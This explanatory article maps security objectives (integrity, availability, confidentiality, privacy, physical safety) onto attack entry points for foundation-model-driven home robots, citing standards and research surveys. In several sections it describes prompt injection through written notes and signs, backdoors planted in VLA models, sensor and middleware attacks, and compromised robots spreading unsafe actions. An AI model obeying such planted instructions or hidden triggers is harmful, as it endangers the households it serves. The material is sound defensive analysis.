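# Security objectives and attack surfaces in robotic and embodied AI systems

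## What makes up an embodied AI system, and what counts as an attack on it?

An embodied AI system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them, with a learned model choosing at least some of its actions. Home robots, delivery drones and self-driving cars can all fit this definition. Most robots do not fit it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes them as machines that repeat a programmed sequence or follow a human at a remote control. Since the early 2020s, roboticists have been adding foundation models, which are large neural networks that learn from broad collections of text, images and other data. A robot that can use such a model, either on board or remotely, can take an instruction in ordinary language and attempt it in a room that no engineer prepared.

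The security of embodied AI systems concerns deliberate interference with them. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from chatbot security by where the output goes. Harmful text from a chatbot usually stays text, while a robot's software can turn a similar model's output into movement. Researchers can describe an attack on a robot by what it damages or by where it enters the system, and either description requires knowing the robot's internal parts.

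### One request, followed through the machine

Suppose a household robot has wheels, a camera, a microphone and one arm. Its owner talks to it directly or through a phone app, and its software calls a model that the manufacturer runs in the cloud for anything complicated. She asks it for a glass of water.

Some real machines come close to this invented example. In October 2025, the American company 1X opened pre-orders for NEO, a 30-kilogram humanoid that takes a list of chores by voice or through an app. The Czech news article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* (SMARTmania) reports that in an early press trial, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, with a person in a virtual-reality headset steering it throughout. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google engineers Hansen and Xu (2026) describe a demonstration in which Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston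 Dynamics, fetches a popcorn snack in response to a conversational command, with a Google model choosing the steps.

Textbooks traditionally divide a robot's work into sensing, planning and acting. Neupane, Mitra and colleagues (2023), in *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics*, set out what goes into each step and what comes out. Sensing turns camera, laser or GPS data into facts such as the location of an obstacle, planning turns a map into a path, and acting turns the points along that path into commands for the motors. Systems with foundation models have more stages than this. Liu and colleagues describe one pass through the loop as a chain, which in words runs:

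$$(\text{request, context, observation}) \to \text{world state} \to \text{reasoning} \to \text{plan} \to \text{action} \to \text{robot} \to \text{world}$$

In the example, the request is for a glass of water. The stored context holds earlier conversations and long-term memory, which might include a note that the glasses are in the left-hand cupboard. The observation is the raw camera image and the readings from the arm's joints. From these the software computes an estimated world state (a glass at a certain position, a closed cupboard door, a person on the sofa). The model's internal reasoning produces a plan (drive to the kitchen, open the cupboard, take a glass, fill it, return), and the plan leads to an action command, such as a call to a grasping routine with a set of coordinates. The motors run, which changes the robot's state and then the physical world. The camera then takes a new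 picture and the next pass begins.

The estimated state can differ from the real one even when no one is attacking the system. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape but leave its weight or friction uncertain. In their example of a cup-washing task, the gripper closes without securing the cup. The joint readings show that the gripper is closed, but confirming that the cup is inside requires separate evidence. Software that treats a closed gripper as proof that it holds the cup will return without it and record the task as successful. An attacker who can falsify the feedback could cause the same failure deliberately.

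Checking progress by video is still unreliable. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google's current planning model for robots, assigned video frames to the correct one of five task-completion bands 57.4% of the time. Google ran the test itself, without an attacker.

The stages also run at different speeds. Planning a trip to the kitchen can take seconds, but correcting a slipping grip must happen faster. In Helix, a model from the robot maker Figure, one part interprets the scene and the command, and another sends movement commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second, according to the trade-press article New Equipment Digest's *Helix*. Because a distant server is poorly suited to the fast part, the household robot would do well to keep its motor control on board and leave only the planning to the cloud. It could then keep hold of the glass if the connection broke, although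 it would receive no new plans. Google also sells early partners an alternative to this split, a model that Parada describes as suited to robots that must work without a network.

Middleware carries images, plans and commands between the programs that handle these stages. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of seven parts of a robot, alongside perception, planning, policy (the part that selects the next action), motion control, execution and outside infrastructure such as cloud services. A common choice is ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), an open-source platform whose designers, Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022), call the middleware "plumbing" in *Robot Operating System 2*. Programs in ROS 2 communicate through units called nodes. A camera node, for example, publishes images on a named channel, called a topic, and any number of other nodes can subscribe to it. Nodes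 use services for quick questions and answers, and actions for long jobs such as driving to the kitchen, because actions send back progress reports and can be cancelled.

In ROS 2, a program can publish messages on a topic without identifying its subscribers. Macenski and colleagues present this as a convenience for developers, who can watch the messages on any topic by subscribing to it, without changing anything else. An intruder who reaches an unprotected ROS 2 network can read the messages in the same way.

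### Readable plans and direct actions

These systems use three kinds of foundation model. A large language model (LLM) takes text and generates text, such as a list of steps or program code. A vision-language model (VLM) also accepts images. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions directly. Gong and colleagues place LLMs and VLMs in the planning part of the robot, and VLAs in both planning and policy.

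Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe how a VLA works inside. A visual encoder converts the camera image into lists of numbers. A language model combines these with the instruction and, in some systems, with the positions of the joints. An action decoder then produces the commands, either by picking each movement from a fixed set of options, much as a chatbot picks its next word, or by computing continuous values. The whole is a probability distribution over actions,

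$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$$

which reads as the probability of action *a* at time *t*, given everything the sensors have recorded so far and the instruction *l*. The symbol *θ* stands for the model's learned parameters. Many VLAs output a chunk of several future actions from a single observation. This makes the motion smoother, but the robot replans less often, and by the end of a chunk it is moving on the strength of an old picture.

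Most VLAs learn by imitation. Engineers collect demonstrations, usually with a person steering the robot, and adjust *θ* to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\right]$$

This quantity falls as the model assigns higher probability to the actions in the demonstrations. The formula does not distinguish good demonstrations from bad ones, so whoever supplies them can influence what the robot later does.

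For security, these designs differ mainly in what a person can inspect before the robot moves. If an LLM or VLM writes out the plan for the glass of water, the owner or a checking program can read it and block any step that doesn't belong. Liu and colleagues regard this as a natural checkpoint, but one that achieves little if the downstream software accepts every plan by default. A VLA working alone may never write out a plan. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* presents this as an advantage, because explicit descriptions of objects are brittle for things like towels, which have no fixed shape. Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker who corrupts the training of such a model can build in harmful behaviour that no human-readable plan ever reveals.

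Current products often combine a vision-language model (VLM) with a vision-language-action model (VLA). In Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, a VLM plans the steps and tracks progress, and a VLA converts vision and language into motor control. A readable plan shows the steps the VLM chose but not how the VLA carries them out. The step "pick up the glass" can be appropriate while the VLA closes the gripper on a kettle.

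### Who can reach the robot

It helps to sort attackers by the access they start with. The attacker with the least access can only speak to the robot, and might be a guest, a child or someone outside an open window. If the software does not check who is talking, it processes this person's words the same way as the owner's.

A second attacker might leave something in the room for the camera to see, such as a sign, a label or a printed pattern on a piece of furniture. He doesn't need to be there when the robot drives past. Liu and colleagues note that viewing angle, distance, lighting and obstruction all affect whether such an object works.

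An attacker on the same network may be a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, or someone who has already taken over another device in the house. What the attacker can do from there depends on configuration. ROS 2 includes encryption, authentication and access control, but these features are off by default, according to *ROS 2 Security* in the ROS 2 documentation. Even after an operator turns them on, a program with faulty security files will still start without protection unless the operator has also chosen strict enforcement.

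An attacker who controls the owner's cloud account doesn't need to be in the house or on its network, because the system treats him as the owner. What he can then do depends on the product. SMARTmania reports that NEO's owner can steer the robot from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a headset, and can grant access to a 1X employee, who then sees the home through the cameras in the robot's head. The owner has to schedule that session and approve it by voice or phone. An attacker with the account could use any function that requires nothing else.

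The last type of attacker supplies a model or its training data, and may complete the attack before the household buys the robot. The opportunity for such attacks is large. Developers commonly train VLAs on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about one million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions, and Li and colleagues warn that VLA training data in general can come from unvetted sources.

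Attackers with the same access can still differ in what they know about the model. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access includes the model's parameters and other internals. Gray-box access lies between the two, but the surveys define it differently. For Gong and colleagues, it means seeing some of the model's internal signals; for Liu and colleagues, it can mean knowing the architecture or the list of skills the robot can call. Two experiments labeled gray-box may therefore assume attackers with quite different knowledge. Some white-box knowledge is public, since Gong and colleagues list several VLAs with publicly available components, including OpenVLA. An attacker whose target runs on one of these models can study a copy, although the manufacturer may have trained its own version further.

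### The same accident with and without an attacker

Safety deals with harm from any cause, including glare, bad planning and worn parts, while security deals with harm that somebody causes on purpose. For example, a robot carrying a full glass might hit a low stool and drop the glass because sunlight floods its camera and the software misses the stool. That is a safety problem. If the software misses the stool because somebody has stuck a printed pattern on it that makes the model overlook it, the same accident is also a security problem. Liu and colleagues use nearly the same example to separate the two fields.

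The distinction between accidents and attacks changes what counts as good evidence. An engineer can estimate how often the sun will be at an angle that makes the camera miss a stool, and calculate a yearly accident rate from that. The rate doesn't apply when an attacker looks for a pattern that causes the same failure and leaves it there every day. Some remedies can work in both cases. For example, a bumper switch that cuts power to the wheels works regardless of why the camera missed the stool, provided the attacker cannot reach the switch.

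An attack requires intent and a lack of authority, but it need not cause visible damage. Copying the robot's recordings is an attack even if the robot still delivers the water on time. A failed errand is weak evidence of an attack, because these robots often fail without being attacked. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports Figure's own results from September 2026, in which its robots completed 56% of trials of chores such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. Showing that an attack worked therefore requires showing that the robot would have done better without it.

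Liu and colleagues list integrity, availability, confidentiality or privacy, and physical safety as an attacker's possible targets. Treating confidentiality and privacy separately gives five security objectives. Integrity means that the robot carries out the errand its owner set, using instructions, images and software that nobody has altered without authorization. Availability means that it responds when she asks and brings the water while she still wants it. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read her password, the stored recordings and the manufacturer's model files. Privacy concerns what the robot learns about the household during the errand, such as what letters are on the table and who is at home, and where that information goes. Physical safety means that nobody is cut, scalded or knocked over during the errand, even if somebody is tampering with the robot.

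## How are the five security objectives defined?

The US Congress defined three of the five objectives, confidentiality, integrity and availability, in the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002. The act requires federal agencies to preserve all three in their information and computers. Agencies apply the definitions through *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The other two objectives, privacy and physical safety, have less settled definitions, and researchers disagree about whether either should count as a separate objective.

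### Three definitions written for information

In FIPS 199, confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure," which includes protecting personal privacy and proprietary information. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction." It also covers authenticity and non-repudiation, the latter meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent something. Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information."

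An agency then rates how much damage the loss of each objective would do, for every type of information it holds. The ratings are low, moderate and high, and high covers death, life-threatening injury, major financial loss or the failure of one of the agency's main functions. The result for one type of information, *i*, is its security category:

$$SC(i) = \{(\text{confidentiality}, c_i),\ (\text{integrity}, n_i),\ (\text{availability}, a_i)\}$$

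The category for a whole system takes the highest rating found under each objective:

$$SC(\text{system}) = \{(\text{confidentiality}, \max_i c_i),\ (\text{integrity}, \max_i n_i),\ (\text{availability}, \max_i a_i)\}$$

NIST gives the example of a power plant that supplies a military base. The plant's live sensor readings need no confidentiality, but losing their integrity or availability would have a high impact. For its routine office records, losing any of the three would have a low impact. The system is therefore rated low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The managers then raise the confidentiality rating to moderate, because an intruder could also learn how the control system works.

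The same arithmetic works for the household robot. Its maker might give gripper readings no rating for confidentiality and a high one for integrity and availability, and rate video of the home high for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability. The robot as a whole would then rate high for all three. That overall rating is correct as a worst case, but an engineer deciding which data to encrypt and which to deliver quickly still needs the separate ratings.

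FIPS 199 also makes a simplification that suits offices better than robots. NIST acknowledges that both information and running programs need protection, but it leaves the programs out of the rating because it assumes the information already accounts for the worst case. In a robot, the running program moves the arm, so a fault in it can injure someone even if every stored record is correct. FIPS 199 lets agencies add their own security designators, so it does not prevent a robot's maker from using more than three objectives.

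### What each definition must add for a robot

The definition of integrity needs the most additions. A cryptographic checksum can verify that the robot's model file is unchanged since the maker signed it, but not that a glass is where the robot's software places it. Liu and colleagues distinguish the integrity of instructions from the integrity of facts. An attacker can forge an object's position or the feedback from a grasp without changing the owner's instruction, and a planner that follows the instruction faithfully will then produce the wrong plan. Forged facts can also look more innocent than a malicious command, so a filter for dangerous wording may miss them.

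For a robot, integrity has to include limits on what each piece of information may influence, because even genuine information can cause trouble if the robot gives it too much authority. Suppose a visitor leaves a written instruction on the kitchen counter, and the robot reads it correctly and obeys it. The visitor has directed the robot's work, but under a narrow reading of FIPS 199 there is no loss of integrity, because nobody has modified or destroyed any stored information. Liu and colleagues describe the limits in terms of what scene text may change, which skills it may call on and whether it can alter safety rules.

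Integrity must also cover actions. A program between the model and the motors could replace one movement command with another. The arm would then do something that no authorized software ordered, even if the model file, the camera image and the written plan were all intact.

The federal definition of availability already contains the word "timely." A robot needs a number. For a function *f*, a request made at time *t* and a deadline set by the task, the condition is

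$$R_f(t) \le D_f$$

where *R* is the time the function takes to respond correctly and *D* is the longest delay that the task allows. The deadline differs greatly within one machine. At Helix's rate of 200 movement commands a second, each command has 5 milliseconds, while a route plan can take seconds.

Average uptime is a poor substitute for this condition. A robot that works 99.9% of the time could be out of action for almost nine hours a year, which nobody may notice if those hours fall at night. A single second without a working stop button could matter far more.

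Confidentiality needs less change, because the federal definition already mentions proprietary information. For the household robot, that includes the parameters of its learned policy and the map of the home, which could show a burglar where the doors and the safe are. Confidentiality also fails if the robot's answers or movements reveal what is in protected files. Liu and colleagues cite work in which an embodied model exposed whether a particular example was in its training data (membership information).

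Passwords and keys deserve a higher rating than their content alone suggests. Under FIPS 199, an agency must protect system information, such as password files, at the level of the most sensitive user information on the system. For the robot, that would mean protecting the cloud password as carefully as the bedroom video it unlocks.

### How industrial control changes the priorities

Power stations, railways and factories used computers to move heavy equipment before homes did. Engineers call these computers operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office information technology (IT). The current US guidance is the *Guide to Operational Technology Security*, which NIST published in September 2023 as SP 800-82 Revision 3. It ranks integrity and availability first, then confidentiality, and treats safety as an overriding concern.

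An office can usually restart a faulty computer, but a continuous industrial process may not tolerate even a brief stop. Operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead and test software updates thoroughly before installing them. OT equipment also commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment. A known flaw can therefore remain unfixed much longer in a plant than in an office.

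Some ordinary security measures are dangerous in this setting. NIST advises strict control of access to OT without hampering its operators, and treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. For example, a password on the household robot's settings is sensible, but one on its emergency stop would make the robot more dangerous to its owner, even though it would also protect the robot from strangers.

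The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the main international standards for industrial security, the ISA/IEC 62443 series, which reflects similar priorities. ISA (2017) gives the series' goal as improving "the safety, availability, integrity and confidentiality" of industrial control components and systems. *Industrial Communication Networks* (2013), the Bureau of Indian Standards' synopsis of the part on system requirements, adds that security measures should not be able to cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures, although a temporary loss of something nonessential may be acceptable.

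A robot's maker would therefore have to decide which functions are essential. For the household robot, stopping on command and keeping hold of a hot pan are clearly essential. Fetching water probably isn't, unless the owner cannot fetch it herself. NIST recommends that systems degrade in stages, from full automation to more human involvement and finally to manual control. After an intrusion, a home robot could likewise refuse new errands but still let its owner move the arm.

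Safety appears first in the stated goal of the 62443 series, but it is not among the seven foundational requirements that IEC (2025) lists, so engineers are expected to achieve it by meeting those requirements. They cover checking users' identities, limiting what each user may do, guarding the system against alteration, keeping data secret, restricting where data can travel, responding promptly to incidents and keeping resources available.

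ISA (2007) also defines "security" more broadly than most research on robots does. Its definition includes unintentional interference with a system's proper operation, so a technician who loads the wrong file by mistake has caused a security problem. Research on attacks usually reserves the word for deliberate acts.

The industrial order of priorities does not fit a home well. Confidentiality can come last in a power plant because a stranger gains little from one pressure reading. A home robot's main sensor is a camera that passes through bedrooms, and losing control of its images can do serious harm even if the robot never collides with anyone. For home robots, the industrial guidance is more useful on deadlines and emergency functions than on how to rank confidentiality. The guidance is also under revision. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded guidance on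 artificial intelligence and machine learning in OT, and more material on particular types of system.

### Is physical safety an objective or a consequence?

Gong and colleagues sort risks into security and privacy, and treat safety as an "embodied consequence" of both rather than a separate category. FIPS 199 has much the same structure, since it treats death as a level of impact.

This view is appealing because it keeps the list of objectives short. An outsider who wants the robot to spill boiling water has to change an instruction, a fact, a model or a command, or stop something from arriving in time. Each of these is a loss of integrity or availability, so listing the scald as a separate loss would count one attack twice. It would also mix a property of the machine with an outcome that depends partly on luck, such as where somebody was standing. Robot safety has its own ISO standards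 and its own specialists, who can take over once the security engineer has kept intruders out.

The argument for treating safety as a separate objective, as Liu and colleagues do in their list of an attacker's targets, is that safety and the other objectives do not always fail together. For example, if an attacker alters a robot's route but a bumper switch cuts the power before the robot hits anyone, the robot has lost integrity but remained safe.

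A robot can also injure someone when the other four objectives are met. Suppose the owner has authorized a house guest to order drinks, and the guest deliberately has the robot carry an open kettle to where a toddler is playing. The water scalds the child, even though the request came from an authorized person, nobody altered the images or the model, the robot responded promptly, and no secret leaked.

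Defenders of the shorter list of objectives can reply that no guest has authority to order an injury, so the robot lost integrity when it obeyed. This is a good reply, but it works only if someone has already specified which movements nobody may order, and that specification is a safety requirement. The disagreement is therefore partly about which objective should cover this requirement. Anyone who leaves safety out of the objectives has to include the requirement explicitly under integrity.

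A security engineer also needs safety as an objective because other objectives can conflict with it. If the robot detects tampering while it is carrying a pan of hot oil, switching off at once would protect its integrity but might make it drop the pan. NIST's OT guide rules out security measures that impair safety, so the security engineer is responsible for preventing a spill as well as for protecting the software.

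Industrial standards treat the two professions as separate but link their work. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019) offers guidance on applying the 62443 series together with IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which concerns controls that must work correctly to prevent harm. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) covers attacks that could leave a machine unable to keep operating safely. Both documents are compatible with either side of the dispute because they address safety under attack without settling what to call it.

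A separate objective is better for testing because a tester who checks only whether an attacker changed a command will not learn whether a force limit would have stopped the arm. The double counting is a drawback, but a small one if researchers record the objective and the physical consequence separately, as Liu and colleagues recommend.

### Is privacy part of confidentiality?

The federal definition of confidentiality includes "means for protecting personal privacy," and Liu and colleagues put privacy and confidentiality in one category. There is a good case for this, because the owner loses both if a stranger watches the household robot's video, and encryption and access control protect both. Access rules can also be detailed enough to limit a support worker to one camera for twenty minutes and prohibit using the video for anything except fixing the fault. On this view, most privacy problems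 come from careless rules about who may see what, and better rules would solve them.

Gong and colleagues define privacy more broadly, as protection of sensitive information from "excessive collection, inference, retention, exposure, or misuse." Of these, only exposure is clearly a confidentiality issue. For example, a robot that films a bathroom when it has no task there has collected too much, even if nobody watches the recording.

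NIST's *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems* (Brooks, Garcia et al., 2017), known as NISTIR 8062, made the distinction between security and privacy usable for engineers. It attributes security problems to unauthorized behavior and notes that privacy problems can also arise from processing that the system's operator has authorized. For example, some communities objected to smart electricity meters mainly because the readings could show the electricity company, an authorized recipient, what people did at home. They were less worried that the company would lose the data.

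NISTIR 8062 sets three engineering objectives for privacy, meant to be used alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability. Predictability means that people can make reliable assumptions about what a system does with personal information. A guest who sees the household robot parked in a corner should be able to tell whether it is recording. Manageability means that someone can correct, delete or selectively disclose specific information. The owner could remove her bedroom from the robot's map without erasing the kitchen. Disassociability means that the system handles information without linking it to a person or device beyond what the job requires. To avoid a person in the hallway, the robot needs the person's position and speed but not their name.

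These objectives describe what a system must be able to do but give little guidance on which uses of information are acceptable. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum addressed that question in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In her theory, every social setting has norms about how information should travel, and a flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness does not expect the doctor to tell the patient's employer. In her later book *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information is passed on.

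During a support session, the household robot's owner might let an employee of the manufacturer look through the camera to free a jammed gripper, much as NEO's owner can admit a 1X employee by appointment. Her father is visiting, and the employee sees his heart medicine on the table. Nothing improper has happened so far. The terms of service allow employees to use support video for product improvement, and the employee then adds "heart patient in household" to a marketing file. The employee had permission to see the image, no outsider has seen it, and no access control has failed. But the purpose has changed from repairing a gripper to marketing, and the father never agreed to either use. In Nissenbaum's terms, information about his health has moved under the wrong transmission principle.

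Stricter terms of service would have helped. A defender of the narrower view could argue that a rule limiting the video to repairs would have made the marketing entry an ordinary breach of confidentiality. But to know that the rule should exist, its author needs some idea of what the father could reasonably expect. The definition of confidentiality doesn't include one, because it covers whatever restrictions somebody has authorized, including bad ones.

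Contextual integrity is harder to apply to home robots because it relies on established norms. Norms about doctors are old, but few people have lived with a mobile robot whose camera and movements a stranger can sometimes control. Nissenbaum treats a departure from established norms as a presumptive violation, which its supporters can overcome by showing that it serves the values of the setting better. This gives people a way to argue about home robots, but engineers can't use it to predict the outcome. Researchers who build privacy benchmarks have to choose the norms themselves.

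A manufacturer can also lose confidentiality without anyone losing privacy, for example if a competitor steals the robot's gripper-control model and the model contains nothing about any person. It makes sense to treat confidentiality and privacy as separate objectives and to give an incident both labels when both apply.

### How European law turns the objectives into duties

Two European Union regulations cover much of the same ground as these definitions and, unlike a federal standard or a philosophy paper, bind robot manufacturers. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. It also covers a manufacturer's remote processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so the household robot's cloud planner would count as part of the product.

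The act's essential requirements, in its first annex, follow the three older objectives closely. Where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that they apply, a product must:

- protect the confidentiality of the data it stores, sends or processes, for example by encryption;
- protect the integrity of data, commands, programs and settings against changes the user has not authorized, and report corruption;
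- protect the availability of essential and basic functions, including after an incident;
- process only the data that its intended purpose requires.

The integrity requirement explicitly mentions commands, which suits a robot better than the federal definition does. The requirement to limit data covers part of privacy, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation deals with personal data more fully. In the risk assessment, the manufacturer must consider the effect of incidents on users' health and safety, but the list has no separate requirement for physical safety.

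The act entered into force in December 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, including those in products already on the market, with an early warning due within 24 hours. The essential requirements apply from December 11, 2027. In the meantime, internet-connected radio equipment, including any robot with Wi-Fi and an internet connection, has had to meet cybersecurity rules under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive since August 2025.

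The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) treats integrity as a safety duty, but only for the parts of a machine that could hurt someone. It applies from January 20, 2027, and replaces a 2006 directive. Under section 1.1.9 of Annex III, on protection against corruption, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must identify safety-critical software and data, protect them against accidental or intentional corruption, and ensure that the machine collects evidence when somebody intervenes in that software.

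Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, where the risks make this appropriate. A wireless machine must not become dangerous when its connection fails, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. The control system must also keep machines with self-evolving behavior within their defined task and movement space. The term "self-evolving behavior" fits a robot that continues to learn in the home more clearly than one whose parameters stay fixed after sale.

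The Machinery Regulation does not cover every robot, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules. A warehouse robot arm is plainly machinery, but the maker of a home robot would first have to establish whether it is a household appliance. Where both regulations apply, the manufacturer has to satisfy both, although evidence prepared for one can support the other.

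The table gives the definitions in the form that suits an embodied AI system, with an example of each loss from the household robot.

| Objective | What it protects | Example of its loss in the home robot | Source of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Instructions, facts, models and actions, against change or influence without authority | Someone forges the position of the glass, and the robot reaches for a vase | NIST, FIPS 199; extended to facts by Liu and colleagues |
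| Availability | Functions that authorized users need, within the task's deadline | Someone floods the network, and the owner's stop command arrives too late | NIST, FIPS 199; time-critical response from NIST, SP 800-82 |
| Confidentiality | Data, credentials, maps and learned policies, against unauthorized reading | A stranger copies the floor plan of the home | NIST, FIPS 199 |
| Privacy | People, against inappropriate collection, inference, use or sharing of information about them | A support worker records a visitor's illness for marketing | Gong and colleagues; NISTIR 8062; Nissenbaum |
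| Physical safety | People and property, against unacceptable risk of physical harm, including during an attack | An authorized guest has the robot carry an open kettle to a toddler | NIST, SP 800-82, as overriding priority; Liu and colleagues, as an attacker's target |

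## How does an attack's objective differ from its entry point?

The five objectives describe what people can lose, but not where the attacker got in. Suppose an attacker makes the household robot hand its owner a vase when she asked for a glass. The robot's integrity has failed, but the attacker may have changed the camera image, forged the position of the glass, planted a fault in the model before the sale, or altered a message on the home network. Each of these attacks needs a different repair.

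Many researchers sort attacks by technique. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories. Jailbreaking gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse, a backdoor is hidden behavior that a particular trigger switches on, and prompt injection plants instructions in material the model reads. These categories work for the paper because it covers only the language model that does the planning and leaves out attacks on vision and motor control. For a whole robot, the categories don't specify where an attack enters. An injected instruction might come from a screen in the living room, a stored document or another robot.

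### The first boundary that fails

Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the first trust boundary it compromises. A trust boundary is a point where information passes into a part of the system that relies on it or has more authority, such as the point where a written plan becomes a command to the arm. Their description of an attack has four parts:

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle$$

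Here *B₀* is the first compromised boundary and *M* is the mechanism, or technique. *P* is the propagation path, which lists the later boundaries that the attack's influence crosses. *E* is the final effect on security.

If the visitor leaves a written instruction on the kitchen counter and the robot obeys it by unlocking the back door, *B₀* is the readable scene, *M* is prompt injection through a physical object, *P* runs through the plan and then the action command, and *E* is a loss of integrity that leaves the house unlocked. An investigator who classified the attack by its last step would inspect the arm and find nothing wrong with it, because the motors did what the command specified.

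The visitor could also get the door open by speaking to the robot, which would change *B₀* but not *E*. If he used a different note to keep the robot in the kitchen all afternoon, *B₀* and *M* would stay the same, but *E* would become a loss of availability.

### Twelve entry points in five layers

Liu and colleagues list twelve places where an attack can begin and call each one an attack surface. Other engineers use "attack surface" for all the places in a system where an attacker can act, so "entry point" is a clearer name for a single place.

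The development and supply-chain layer has one entry point, which covers training data, model files and other components before the robot goes into service. INFUSE, a 2026 attack in Liu and colleagues' collection, plants a backdoor in a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The backdoor survives fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), so a manufacturer that downloads the model and adapts it to its own robot could pass the backdoor on to its customers.

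The information-input layer has five entry points:

- **The owner's instructions.** Gong and colleagues describe SABER (2026), in which small, plausible changes to an instruction altered the actions that a VLA predicted, although the model and the controller stayed the same.
- **Context and memory.** An attacker could plant a false note in the robot's long-term memory about where the glasses are.
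- **Readable objects in the room.** PI3D (2026) tested objects carrying text, placed so that a moving camera could still read them.
- **Sensors.** *Phantom Menace* (2026) aimed physical signals at the sensors of VLA-controlled robots, in simulation and on real hardware.
- **World state.** Forged feedback that the gripper is holding a glass would corrupt the software's estimate directly.

The cognition and decision layer covers the model's internal reasoning, its plan, and the interface that turns the plan into action. Some VLAs generate reasoning text before they act. In an experiment by Trinh and colleagues, reported by Gong and colleagues, corrupting that text while leaving the image and instruction unchanged made the robot worse at handling objects. An attacker who reached the plan might reorder its steps, so that the robot tips the jug before putting the glass underneath. At the action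 interface, an attacker might change the coordinates in a call to the grasping routine.

One entry point in the infrastructure and collaboration layer is middleware, networks and cloud services. For example, an intruder on an unprotected ROS 2 network could publish false messages. Another entry point is communication between robots. In InfectBot's (2026) simulations, one compromised robot spread unsafe actions to the others in its team.

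The last layer, physical execution and availability, has a single entry point. An attack begins here if an attacker sends commands directly to the motors or tampers with the stop function. Liu and colleagues exclude attacks that begin elsewhere, even if they end in a wrong movement.

### One way in, several losses

An attacker on the link between the household robot and its cloud planner could copy the kitchen video, change a command from the planner, or block the command so that the robot waits at the sink. Copying the video violates confidentiality and privacy, changing the command violates integrity, and blocking it violates availability. Shaikh and colleagues studied an attacker in the same position, between a robot vacuum and the cloud language model it relied on. Gong and colleagues report that Shaikh's team showed the attacker could suppress information about obstacles, falsify the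 robot's feedback to its user, and replace safe outputs with unsafe motor commands.

No single remedy covers all of this. Encryption and authentication make it much harder to read or change messages, but an attacker can still block messages he cannot read. Gong and colleagues also cite research that used the size and timing of encrypted messages to work out when a robot vacuum was cleaning and what the household's routines were.

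Conversely, attacks through different entry points can have the same objective. If an owner finds a robot motionless in the hallway, the cause might be an altered image, since FreezeVLA (2025) used images to make VLAs stop acting. It might also be a sound. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (2026), whose tests included audio, exploited a model's safety responses to make a robot repeatedly refuse or stop. A flood of network traffic could also delay every plan until it was useless. All of these are losses of availability, and the owner cannot tell them apart by looking at the robot. A filter for altered images would not stop the flood of traffic.

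The grid below applies all five objectives to the household robot. Reasoning, plans and action calls share a row, and the row on other robots assumes the home has a second robot. The cells list possible losses, some of which researchers have not demonstrated.

| Entry point | Integrity | Availability | Confidentiality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, data and components | A trigger makes the robot fetch the wrong object | A trigger makes it freeze | A tampered software package copies out its keys | Queries reveal whose recordings trained the model | A trigger makes it grip a hand too hard |
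| Owner's instructions | A guest changes the errand | A guest keeps it busy all day | A guest obtains the door code | A guest learns when the owner is out | A guest has it carry an open kettle to a toddler |
| Context and memory | A false note sends it to the wrong cupboard | A false note makes it refuse errands | A thief copies the saved alarm code | A thief learns when the owner takes her medicine | A false note marks a hot stove as cold |
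| Readable objects | A sign redirects it | A sign keeps it in one room | A sign gets it to read out a password | A sign has it film a bedroom | A sign sends it toward the stairs |
| Sensors | A printed pattern passes a vase off as a glass | A bright light blinds the camera | The raw camera feed exposes the code to a safe | The raw microphone signal exposes a conversation | A pattern hides a stool |
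| World state | A forged position sends the arm to the wrong shelf | A doorway falsely marked as blocked traps it | The map exposes where the safe is | The list of detected people shows who is home | False grip feedback lets a hot pan fall |
| Reasoning, plans and action calls | An altered plan adds a trip to the back door | An altered plan never ends | Exposed reasoning text repeats a password | An exposed plan describes a visitor's care | Altered coordinates swing the arm at head height |
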